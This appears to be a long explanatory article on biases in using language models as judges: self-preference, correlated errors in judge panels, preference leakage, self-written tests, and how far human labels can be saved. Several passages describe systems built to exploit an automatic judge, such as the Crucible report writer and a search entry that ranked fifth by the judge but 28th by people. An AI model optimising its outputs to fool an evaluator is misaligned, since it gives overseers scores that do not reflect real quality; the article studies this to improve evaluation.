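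When one model's answers served as the key for grading others, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and misses the other 40 questions, including the 20 that the judge missed. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge marks 72 of the weaker model's answers correct (60 + 12). A stronger model gets all of the judge's 80 right and 10 more. At the same rate of agreement on the 10 questions they both miss, the judge marks 86 of its answers correct (80 + 6). The models' true scores of 60 and 90 are 30 points apart, but the judge's scores are only 14 points apart.

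Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

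Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on 1.3% (0.20 × 0.20 × 1/3), so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, they exceed that expected agreement by 14.7 points out of a possible 34.7, which gives a similarity of 0.42. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and one is the maximum. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that are nearly undecided count as similar even if their top choices differ.

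Nine judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. The largest Qwen2.5 judge marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5 model's answers correct, compared with 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. But when the questions were multiple-choice, Llama got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and this remained true after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. As with self-preference, this may come more from judges sharing the models' mistakes than from favouritism.

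Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Stronger judges make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be more likely to match those of the strong systems they grade. Both studies used models from early 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether the trend has continued.

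### What happens when researchers change the judge

In a November 2026 experiment, five judges from three developers re-judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that a person had already voted on. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) used the verdicts to rank the nine systems involved. The last column shows how much more a judge favoured its own developer's systems than other developers' systems, relative to the human votes. The scale runs from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

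| Judge | Developer | Kendall's tau with human ranking | Preference for own developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 0.89 | +0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.89 | -0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.67 | +0.13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.17 | -0.04 (not significant) |

Knowing which company developed a judge did little to predict its bias. Haiku undervalued Anthropic's systems, while Anthropic's larger judges overvalued them. Luna, the OpenAI judge, had no clear preference for OpenAI's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's, by 0.245 over the human votes. Someone comparing Anthropic's models with Google's could have followed the usual advice to use a judge from another family and chosen Luna, the least reliable of the five. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. The votes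 also show which answers users liked, and those aren't always the more correct ones.

A second judge helped mainly by filtering out Luna's errors. The human votes had a clear winner in 23 pairs of systems. Luna reached a significant verdict on 14 of these and was right on seven. Luna and Haiku agreed on eight pairs and were right on seven, but this left the other 15 without a verdict. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of the 23 pairs, but both got the same pair wrong, so agreement between judges from different developers didn't guarantee a correct verdict, even for the two best judges.

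Changing the judge can also change the winner. On *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether assistants go beyond what users ask for, GPT-5.5 came first with GPT-5.4 as the judge. When the researchers re-ran a sample of 50 dialogues with judges from Anthropic and Moonshot, both put Qwen3.5-397B first, although the broad division into frontier, mid-sized and small models stayed the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared four judges on the Arena-Hard test and found that the two whose rankings differed most disagreed on the order of about 29% of the pairs (tau = 0.42). However, some candidate answers were cut off, which affected the result.

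In *CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the ranking of twelve models stayed the same when the researchers dropped GPT-5.6-Sol's scores for GPT models and used only those of the other judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models had written stories that switch between Chinese and English, and three people also rated 180 of the short ones. Relative to these human ratings, the GPT judge scored GPT models about half a point out of 20 higher than other models, but it did not favour its own stories over those of other GPT models. For longer stories, the human-rated sample was too small to detect a preference of that size.

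In the check, the DeepSeek judge's scores support the ranking, but people might still disagree with it. On the short stories, GPT-5.5 led the best model from another family by 0.235 points. The final score averages two judges, so the GPT judge's leniency raised GPT-5.5's score by about 0.26 points. If the DeepSeek judge treated all families as the human raters did, removing that increase would leave the two models about level.

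A judge can also rate closely related models more harshly. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, had Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview rate 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst, it rated its own generation 0.06 points worse than older ones, after controlling for prompt type and instructions.

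That small difference could reflect how the models actually behaved. A better check is to compare Gemini's scores with those of DeepSeek V3, which scored 582 of the responses. Gemini was harsher by 0.34 points on average. In the one batch that covered all three generations, it was harsher by 0.56, 0.50 and 0.51 points, so it was no more lenient towards its own generation than towards the one before.

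But every response in the audit came from a Gemini model, so a judge that scored all models harshly, and Gemini slightly less harshly, would have produced the same numbers. The human ratings do little to settle this, because the five raters included Keough and three family members.

### Families that cross company lines

Related models can also come from different companies. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, April 2026) tested 12 models that process both images and text. Each model wrote captions for 4,500 images and scored all 12 models' captions, with and without human references, giving 1.3 million scores in total. After adjustment for how generous each judge was and how well each writer scored overall, all 12 judges rated their own captions higher than the other scores predicted.

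Four of the models contained a language model from the Qwen family, though different organisations built them. Nine of the 12 scores these models gave one another were above the expected level. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two later LLaVA models, which inherited parts of its training data or network. Someone who checks only the developer's name would miss some of these connections.

The adjusted scores show how far a judge differs from the other judges in standard deviations, not points, so a judge could stand out clearly even if its preference adds very few points. The adjustment also used no human ratings, so it can't show which judge was closest to human opinion.

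### What a panel gains

A panel of several judges could reduce the influence of any one of them. How much its majority vote gains depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Now suppose the three judges always give the same verdict on some fraction of the items, where they are right 80% of the time, and judge independently on the rest. That fraction equals the correlation between any two judges' errors.

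| Correlation between errors | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 52.0% | 98.5% |
| 0.4 | 85.8% | 71.2% | 88.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.9% | 90.4% | 82.1% |

When the judges' errors are strongly correlated, adding two judges raises accuracy by only about two points. The judges also agree more often, which makes the panel look more reliable, although their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

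Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine judges from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) · r]

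where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For nine judges the result is 2.2, and at this correlation no number of judges could exceed 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, while a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

These figures may overstate the problem for easier tasks. A third of the questions were among those people disagreed on most, and the judges may have shared a reasonable minority reading. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on pairs of chatbot answers.

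The panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on the first collection of questions, but trailed it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. A panel can trail its best member even when the judges' errors are uncorrelated. If one judge is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 86.8% of the time.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product data, reports a more favourable result for panels: its panel of 21 judges, which combined various models and prompts, beat every individual judge despite having only about 2.6 effective votes. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. By the formula above, two judges from the same family have 1.31 effective votes, and two from different families have 1.49. Choosing the second judge from another family therefore helps, but that judge still adds only about half a vote.

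Treating every vote as separate evidence can make a result look more certain than it is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) repeatedly sampled 100 pairs of answers that ten judges had compared. A test that counted every vote separately found a significant result in 79% of the samples. A test that counted each pair once found one in 52%.

A panel can still dilute a preference that only one of its members has. If one of three judges adds six points to its own family's scores, the average rises by two. Koyama and colleagues combined five image-and-text judges, using weights learned from human ratings. The combined judge preferred GPT-4o's captions by 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 1.08 when GPT-4o judged alone. It agreed with people slightly better than GPT-4o did on one collection of captions and slightly worse on another. But averaging does not reduce a preference that all the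 members share.

The choice of panel members therefore still matters. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel of all four families with panels in which one judge was related to one of the candidates, and 18.5% of the outcomes changed. Some of these would probably have changed with any change of judges. In an analysis by Arena (2026), judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. But human votes can't always settle which panel is better. Han and Kim report from the same analysis that even when all twelve judges chose the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Each comparison had just one voter, though, and some voters may have made a choice that most people would reject.

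### Is a match with human labels enough?

Hamel Husain, who teaches developers how to evaluate AI products, argues in *Can I use the same model* (2025) that using one model as both generator and judge is usually fine. He thinks a judge should be assessed by how well it matches human labels. He recommends giving the judge a narrow yes-or-no question and checking it on labelled examples not used to develop the prompt. The check should measure separately how often the judge passes good outputs and how often it fails bad ones. If the match is poor, the developer can try another model.

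This is a strong argument for a team monitoring one product. The labelled examples are outputs of the generator the team actually uses, so any leniency towards that generator shows up as bad outputs that the judge passed. An unrelated judge with a higher error rate on the same examples would be a worse choice. Han and Kim's results also support testing judges rather than relying on the developer's name. Haiku matched the human ranking better than the larger Anthropic judges, which nobody could have known without the votes.

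The argument is weaker when a team compares generators but has labels for only one of them. Suppose two models each fail on 20% of requests, and the judge never marks a good output as a failure. If it catches 70% of its own model's failures and 90% of the other's, it reports failure rates of 14% and 18%, although the models are equally good. With labels only for the judge's own model, the team could measure the 70% catch rate but couldn't tell that the judge is stricter with the other model.

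A close match with the human ranking can also hide a judge's bias towards certain systems if those systems are among the best, as with the translation judge that resembled the 2019 winner. Flash-Lite tied for the closest match even though it clearly preferred Google's two systems, which voters ranked first and fourth of the nine. Anyone relying on such a match needs new human labels when the systems being compared change.

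## What happens when the judge also helped to build the system?

When human labels show that a judge works well on existing systems, developers often use it to build the next ones. They let it pick the best of several outputs, or they train a model on its verdicts or on text it wrote. Some also have it write the test questions. The judge's preferences have then influenced the system or the questions before the evaluation starts.

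### Search systems that rank with the judge

Search is the simplest case, because a judge that grades passages for relevance can also rank them by grade. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) tried this on 75 systems from the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search technology. Each system had returned 100 passages for each of 301 queries. UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to grade relevance, had scored all the systems, and human assessors had graded passages for 27 of the queries.

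The researchers behind that comparison concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors, since the two rankings of systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Clarke and Dietz reply that weak systems, which are easy to tell apart, inflate this figure. Among the top 20 systems, tau was 0.51, so UMBRELA and the assessors ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently.

They then re-sorted every system's passages by UMBRELA's grades, as any developer could have done. This consistently improved the systems according to the human labels, but UMBRELA's ranking of the systems agreed less with the human ranking than it had before the re-sorting.

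| Systems compared | Tau before re-sorting | Tau after re-sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five systems after re-sorting, tau was -0.40, which means the judge and the assessors disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. Their passages were now in the order the judge preferred, so its scores had little room to separate them.

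Some of the fall in agreement might have happened with a fair judge too. Sorting by the same grades makes the systems more alike, and human scores from 27 queries are noisy, so close systems could easily swap places in the ranking. A second set of human labels would show how much of the fall this explains. Neither the similarity nor the noise would explain why the judge's scores came so close to the maximum.

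Clarke's team had also entered two systems in the real competition. The first was designed to exploit the judge, UMBRELA. The team pooled passages from 15 preliminary rankings and used GPT-4o to grade and compare them. This system ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels but 28th under the human assessors' labels. For the second, the team re-sorted the organisers' baseline using a language model's grades, which moved it from ninth to fourth place under the human labels. Both entries ranked in the top five under UMBRELA's labels, but sorting with a model can produce either a real improvement or a mostly illusory one.

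A judge may favour rankings by language models even when nobody designed those rankings to exploit the judge. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) compared judges' scores with human labels for rankings by several language models and for perfect rankings that they had deliberately degraded. They found "a clear and substantial bias in favor of LLM-based rankers", as quoted by Clarke and Dietz.

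### Reports written to satisfy the judge

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how far knowledge of the evaluation can raise a system's scores. The researchers built Crucible, which searches for documents and writes a report from them. The judge, Auto-ARGUE, checks whether each sentence of a report contains "nuggets", facts that a good report should include, and whether the cited documents support that sentence. Human assessors wrote 10 to 20 nuggets for each of 19 report requests, without help from a language model. Crucible and the judge both ran on Llama 3.3 70B.

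Crucible writes a list of likely nuggets, then extracts sentences that address them from the retrieved documents and assembles these into a report with citations. When the researchers discarded every sentence that failed the judge's own citation check, the judge's score for citation support rose by 18% to 20%. When they gave Crucible the assessors' nuggets in place of its own, it covered 44% to 59% more of them. With both the citation check and the assessors' nuggets, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure.

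That last result is a worst case, because a system that has the answer key should score close to one. Partial leaks are more likely. At least one of the questions Crucible generated by itself, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a plaintiff, matched one of the assessors' questions. Dietz and colleagues expect more overlap when a language model drafts the nuggets and people only filter them, as happens in some evaluations.

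They have less evidence on human opinion. The team compared two reports on one request and could not agree which had more relevant facts, although one member trusted the citations more in the report that had passed the judge's checks. At TREC 2025, the citation filter raised the judge's score for citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored at least 0.97. In another part of TREC 2025, human annotators gave the team's methods scores from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the human scores varied far more between methods than the judge's scores for the filtered versions did.

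### The co-adaptation spiral

Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), argues that these effects could reinforce each other across a field, which she calls a co-adaptation spiral. Researchers test a judge on existing systems and approve it because it agrees with people. Developers then find that the judge also works well as a component and adopt it. The next generation of systems shares the judge's preferences, so the judge's scores partly measure how closely a system follows those preferences. Worse systems can then outscore better ones and go into use. A shorter account, *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, adds that the leaderboard still appears sound, which encourages more developers to adopt the judge.

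Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, an old keyword-ranking method. BM25 would then get a perfect score without being a perfect search engine.

Clarke and Dietz's experiment supports the middle of this story, in which systems really improve but the judge becomes less reliable. The claim that companies will deploy worse systems as a result is a prediction, and neither account measures how far this process has gone in any field.

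Feedback from a judge can also make a system's answers worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the material the answers had to conform to. The revised answers were worse than the originals, both when the system answered questions and when it had to follow instructions. In the instruction tests, every further round of revision made the answers worse still, and a judge from another model family did not prevent this.

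### Translations chosen by a metric

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, their paper on machine translation. Interference is direct when a metric chooses among a finished system's outputs, and indirect when the metric influenced the model's training. To measure the direct kind, they had the translation model Tower-v2 write 20 candidates for each sentence, then used a metric to choose the one most similar to the rest. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token.

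The table shows results for Chinese to English. Prometheus 2 and InstructScore are language-model judges, COMET is a metric trained on human ratings, and chrF counts matching characters. Higher is better in every column.

| Candidate chosen by | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | -6.07 |
| COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | -5.83 |
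| Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | -5.99 |
| InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | -4.86 |

COMET and both judges each gave their highest scores to the translations they had selected. When either judge selected the translations, the other judge's score also rose slightly, while COMET and chrF fell. Someone who built the system with Prometheus 2 and checked it with InstructScore would see a slight improvement, even though COMET and chrF had fallen.

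These numbers don't show which metrics were right, but human rankings from two WMT competitions suggest that automatic scores can be badly misleading. In 2024, a version of Tower-v2 that chose its translations with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic scores, but not by human ratings. In 2025, the organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic scores might favour systems that rerank their outputs. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first by automatic scores in all but one language pair, but did considerably worse with human raters, who rated Gemini 2.5 Pro best overall. The fall in rank alone doesn't show the cause, since the metrics could also have missed faults unrelated to how the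 developers built the system.

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested the effect of choosing by metric more directly. The researchers had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each sentence, used each of several metrics to choose one, and had people mark the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Choosing with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. On Chinese to English, people rated the translations chosen with MetricX significantly worse than the greedy ones, although they scored significantly better on other neural metrics. On manuals, for instance, the average human error score rose from 1.70 to 2.60.

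In one Chinese sentence, a seller says an order has not gone out yet and can ship in the afternoon. The greedy translation was slightly awkward but accurate. MetricX and a larger relative of COMET both selected a fluent version that wrongly said the item was out of stock. MetricX also scored that version higher than the greedy one when given the human reference.

Earlier studies, including Fernandes and colleagues (2022), found that people usually preferred translations chosen by a metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from better fluency, and that because newer models are already fluent, choosing by a metric now mainly adds the metric's mistakes. Human raters still scored translations chosen by their average rank across a mixed group of metrics higher than those from greedy decoding, probably because the metrics make different mistakes. Each translation had only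 one human rater, but the same person rated every version of a passage.

### How to read a gap between judge and human scores

Suppose a search system scores 60 with human raters and 70 with a judge. Its developers add the judge as a component, and the scores rise to 64 and 85. The system improved by four points according to the human raters. The judge's gain is 11 points larger, but we can't call that excess false without checking the judge's scale, because a judge might spread its scores more widely than people do.

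Systems built without the judge can show how wide the spread is. If the judge's score rises by s points for each human point on those systems, then

interference = rise in judge score − s × rise in human score

With s = 1.5, a real gain of four points should have raised the judge's score by six, so the interference is 15 − 6 = 9 points. A rival system that people rate at 67, built without the judge, would get about 80.5 from the judge (70 + 1.5 × 7). The first system would therefore lead by 4.5 points on the judge's scores, although people rate the rival three points higher.

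Human scores also have errors. If the real gain could be anywhere from one to seven points, the interference is between 4.5 and 13.5 points, so its size is uncertain but clearly above zero. Nobody could distinguish a nine-point interference from a real improvement using only the judge's scores.

Pombal and colleagues made a similar comparison with real translations. When they replaced a small model with a larger one, COMET and chrF mostly moved in the same direction. When they instead used COMET to choose the small model's outputs, passages whose chrF scores did not change still gained almost two COMET points on average. They found the same kind of distortion when they compared COMET with human scores.

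### Training on the judge's text or verdicts

Interference seems to be weaker and less consistent when the metric only selects training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 sentence pairs, chosen from ten million either at random or by a metric. On English to Chinese, each metric gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection. But on German to English, MetricX scored the model trained on its own selection worse than the one trained on random data.

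A judge has more influence when it also writes the training text. Li and colleagues call the resulting bias preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers. The three large models judged these trained copies, called students, against each other on two sets of general questions.

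Their leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its win rate under the other student's teacher:

leakage = (win rate under own teacher − average of the two win rates) / (average of the two win rates)

The final score is the mean of the two students' scores. If each student wins 62% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other teacher is, its average is 50% and the leakage is (62 − 50)/50, or 24%. The measured score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini was about the same.

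| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | -0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large effects involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may write and judge so similarly that neither would much favour its own student over the other's. The leakage score only measures how far the two judges disagree, so it can't show which was right.

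For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the researchers also changed how closely the judge was related to the teacher and how the student learned.

| Set-up | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the judge's series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from another series by the same developer wrote them | 2.8% |
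| Student trained on the judge's choices between other models' answers | 5.2% |
| Student only saw four of the judge's answers as examples in the prompt | -2.7% |

Training on the judge's verdicts caused much less leakage than training on its text. This is consistent with the bias coming mainly from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage also rose with the share of the judge's text in the training data, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

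The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, so recognition is an unlikely cause. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from was right 82.4% of the time, which shows that the students had inherited something distinctive.

In a separate test, the researchers used human labels to check how GPT-4 judged answers by older models related to it, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the related model was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. Neither telling GPT-4 to avoid bias nor paraphrasing the answers helped. Adjusting GPT-4's scores using a separate set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points.

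### When the judge writes the test

A model can also gain an advantage by writing the test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language in several languages, which all three then translated. Most of their experiments used languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, because the models were too evenly matched on the others.

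The table shows how many places higher a model ranked on its own test than on the tests the other two models wrote, averaged over translation from four languages into English. The models wrote a reference translation along with each text, but the scoring did not use it.

| Set-up | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the test, outside metric scores it | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
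| Model writes the test and scores it | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

When a model both wrote and scored the test, it ranked itself first. As in the study of doctors' questions, the figures in the second row somewhat overstate how much a model raises its own score. If all three models raised their own scores equally, Claude's 0.55 would correspond to about 0.37.

Part of the advantage came from writing the text and its translation together, which seems to lead a model to avoid sentences it can't translate. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts without translations, the outside metric's error score for the resulting test was 8.49, compared with 2.73 when it wrote both. But even with source texts alone, the three models, again as both writer and judge, still raised their own rankings on Bemba by 0.52, 0.25 and 0.76 places.

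Xu and colleagues think the cause is that a model that is weak in a language reuses a few patterns, which it then translates better than other models do. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts in these languages contained heavy repetition. Between the most repetitive and the most varied source texts, the bias under the outside metric fell from 0.24 to 0.17 places for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude.

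In translation, the bias was much smaller when the models wrote their texts in English. The researchers report a similar pattern for chatbot questions, but not for every model. GPT-4.1 favoured itself by about 0.2 places whether it wrote the questions in English, Korean or Bemba. These experiments had no human ratings, so the researchers used the other two models' rankings as a proxy for true quality.

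A self-written test can still be useful when the differences in quality are large. The three models mostly agreed on how to rank three weaker open models, although GPT-4.1 was biased towards one of them.

### Held-out judges, new human labels and disclosure

The obvious remedy is to hold out a judge that developers never use to build or choose a system, only to evaluate it. Switching to a metric with a different name isn't enough if the two metrics are related, as Kovacs and colleagues' results show. Pombal and colleagues tried several replacements for COMET when they compared the 2024 Tower-v2 system, which had used COMET, with three leading language models. Their measure was the version of pairwise accuracy that allows for statistical uncertainty.

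| Metric used for the comparison | Agreement with human ranking |
|---|---|
| COMET, which also chose the translations | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.652 |
| xCOMET | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.456 |
| COMET score predicted from other metrics | 0.685 |

None of the single replacements beat COMET. The last row shows the researchers' own correction. They trained a model to predict COMET's scores from those of several other metrics, using translations that COMET had not influenced, and used the predictions in place of the real scores. The gain was small, and the method requires knowing which metric the developers used.

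Developers can also compromise a held-out judge without training on it. Suppose they try 20 equally good versions of a system and keep the one the judge scores highest. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the winner's score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Because the judge helped select the winner, developers need at least new test items to score it fairly.

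Dietz argues that developers can eventually build any automatic safeguard into their systems, including panels of judges and varied prompts. The safeguard would then be useless for measurement, but the systems would not necessarily get worse. When Kovacs and colleagues used a group of metrics to choose translations, human raters scored the results higher. Evaluators would need a different way to measure such improvements.

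She proposes instead that people judge the current systems anew in every round of evaluation. She says developers can't build human judgment into a system as a reusable component. That is true only of judgments people have not yet made, since developers can train on published ratings, as they did for COMET. People can also contribute before scoring starts. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* recommends that experts write the facts a good answer must contain and that a model check the text for them. As the Crucible experiment showed, this protects an evaluation only while those facts stay secret and hard to guess. Dietz and colleagues therefore recommend blinded evaluation platforms, which keep the test material from developers.

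Evaluators also need to know which models the developers used to write or filter training data, choose outputs and write tests. Without this, they can't tell whether a judge is held out, or which systems most need human checking. Li and colleagues' classifier suggests that evaluators could detect some undisclosed links from the text alone. But it only had to choose among three possible teachers, and each student had learned from just one, while commercial models may have learned from many.

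## How many human judgments can a model judge save?

Evaluators who need new human labels for every new system may need fewer of them if they also use a model judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) calculates that a judge no more accurate than the system it scores can save at most half of the labels, however many outputs it scores.

### A judge that reverses the ranking

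Suppose the judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Systems A and B both get those 70 right, and A gets 10 more right while B gets 20 more, so their true scores are 80 and 90. The evaluator has no answer key and uses the judge's answers instead.

Both systems match the judge on the 70 questions it got right. The judge is wrong on the other 30, and because each question has two possible answers, a system matches it there only by also being wrong. A is wrong on 20 of these questions, so it scores 90. B is wrong on 10, so it scores 80. B loses a point for each extra question it answers correctly, and a perfect system would score 70.

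This result assumes that the better systems are right wherever the judge is right. That isn't quite true of real models, but Dorner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a better classifier is usually right on most of the items a worse one gets right. With more than two answer options, the systems' wrong answers don't always match the judge's. If they match 60% of the time, the average that Kim, Garg and colleagues found for pairs of models, A scores 82 and B scores 76, so the gap is smaller but the order is still wrong.

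To illustrate the reversal, Dorner and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They corrected some of Claude Sonnet's mistakes to create two imaginary models that were 5 and 10 points more accurate. When they graded the models against GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, the more accurate models ranked lower. When Llama 3 70B judged ten real models, the ranking was badly out of order but not fully reversed.

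### Why high agreement does not protect a ranking

A judge can mistakenly pass a bad output, which raises a system's score, or fail a good one, which lowers it. Agreement with people counts both mistakes the same way. If a judge agrees with people on 90 of 100 outputs, its ten mistakes could all be bad outputs it passed or all good ones it failed. One system with a true score of 75 could therefore get 85, while another with a true score of 90 gets 80.

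If the judge agrees with people at rate a, its bias can be as large as 1 − a in either direction. It can then rank two systems in the wrong order whenever their true scores differ by less than 2(1 − a). At 85% agreement, about what GPT-4 achieved on MT-Bench's chatbot questions, it can misorder systems that are less than 30 points apart. For two systems that are two points apart, only agreement above 99% would guarantee the right order.

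These are worst cases. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge that gave the correct MMLU answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It ranked the models almost perfectly because its mistakes did not depend on which model it was scoring.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

If people label a random sample of the outputs, evaluators can measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

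estimate = judge's average over many outputs + average of (human score − judge score) over the labelled outputs

Suppose the judge passes 82% of 10,000 outputs. On another 100 outputs, people pass 90 and the judge passes 82. Adding this 8-point difference to the judge's 82% gives an estimate of 90%. This method is unbiased, whatever mistakes the judge makes.

But the correction itself is uncertain, because it comes from only 100 labels. It often helps to use the judge less heavily, with a weight w:

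estimate = human average on the labelled outputs − w × (judge's average on the labelled outputs − judge's average over many outputs)

With w = 1 this is the first formula, and with w = 0 it doesn't use the judge's scores. If the judge scores the labelled sample unusually high, the sample probably contains more good outputs than usual, so the human average should come down a little.

To see how much this saves, suppose the judge has scored so many outputs that we know its overall average exactly. The remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled sample. Statisticians measure it by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Each label contributes

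V = Var(human) − 2w × Cov(human, judge) + w² × Var(judge)

Here the covariance, Cov, measures how strongly the human and judge scores rise and fall together. V is smallest when w = Cov(human, judge) / Var(judge), which gives

V = Var(human) × (1 − r²), where r² = Cov(human, judge)² / [Var(human) × Var(judge)]

The number r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores across one system's outputs. The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to V, so the judge multiplies the worth of each label by at most

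1 / (1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.5 between the judge's scores and human labels makes 100 human labels as useful as 133, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them as useful as 526. Dorner and colleagues prove that for right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased method can do better with the same data unless it also uses the content of the questions.

### A worked case

Suppose the judge and the system each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so the system matches the judge on 82%. The system's true score is 90%, so the judge bias is 0.82 − 0.90 = −0.08.

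The covariance is 0.81 − 0.90 × 0.82 = 0.072. The variances are 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 for the true score and 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476 for the judge's score. Therefore

r² = 0.072² / (0.09 × 0.1476) ≈ 0.39

and 1 / (1 − 0.39) is about 1.64. With the best weight, about 0.49, 100 labels are worth about 164. The typical error of the estimate falls from 3.0 points to 2.3. With w = 1, the same 100 labels would be worth only 96, so the simplest correction is slightly worse than ignoring the judge.

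Having the judge score more outputs soon adds little, because only the labelled sample shows how the judge goes wrong, and that sample stays the same size. With 1,000 outputs that only the judge has scored, the 100 labels are as informative as 155 labels without the judge. With 10,000, they are as informative as 163.

### The factor-of-two limit

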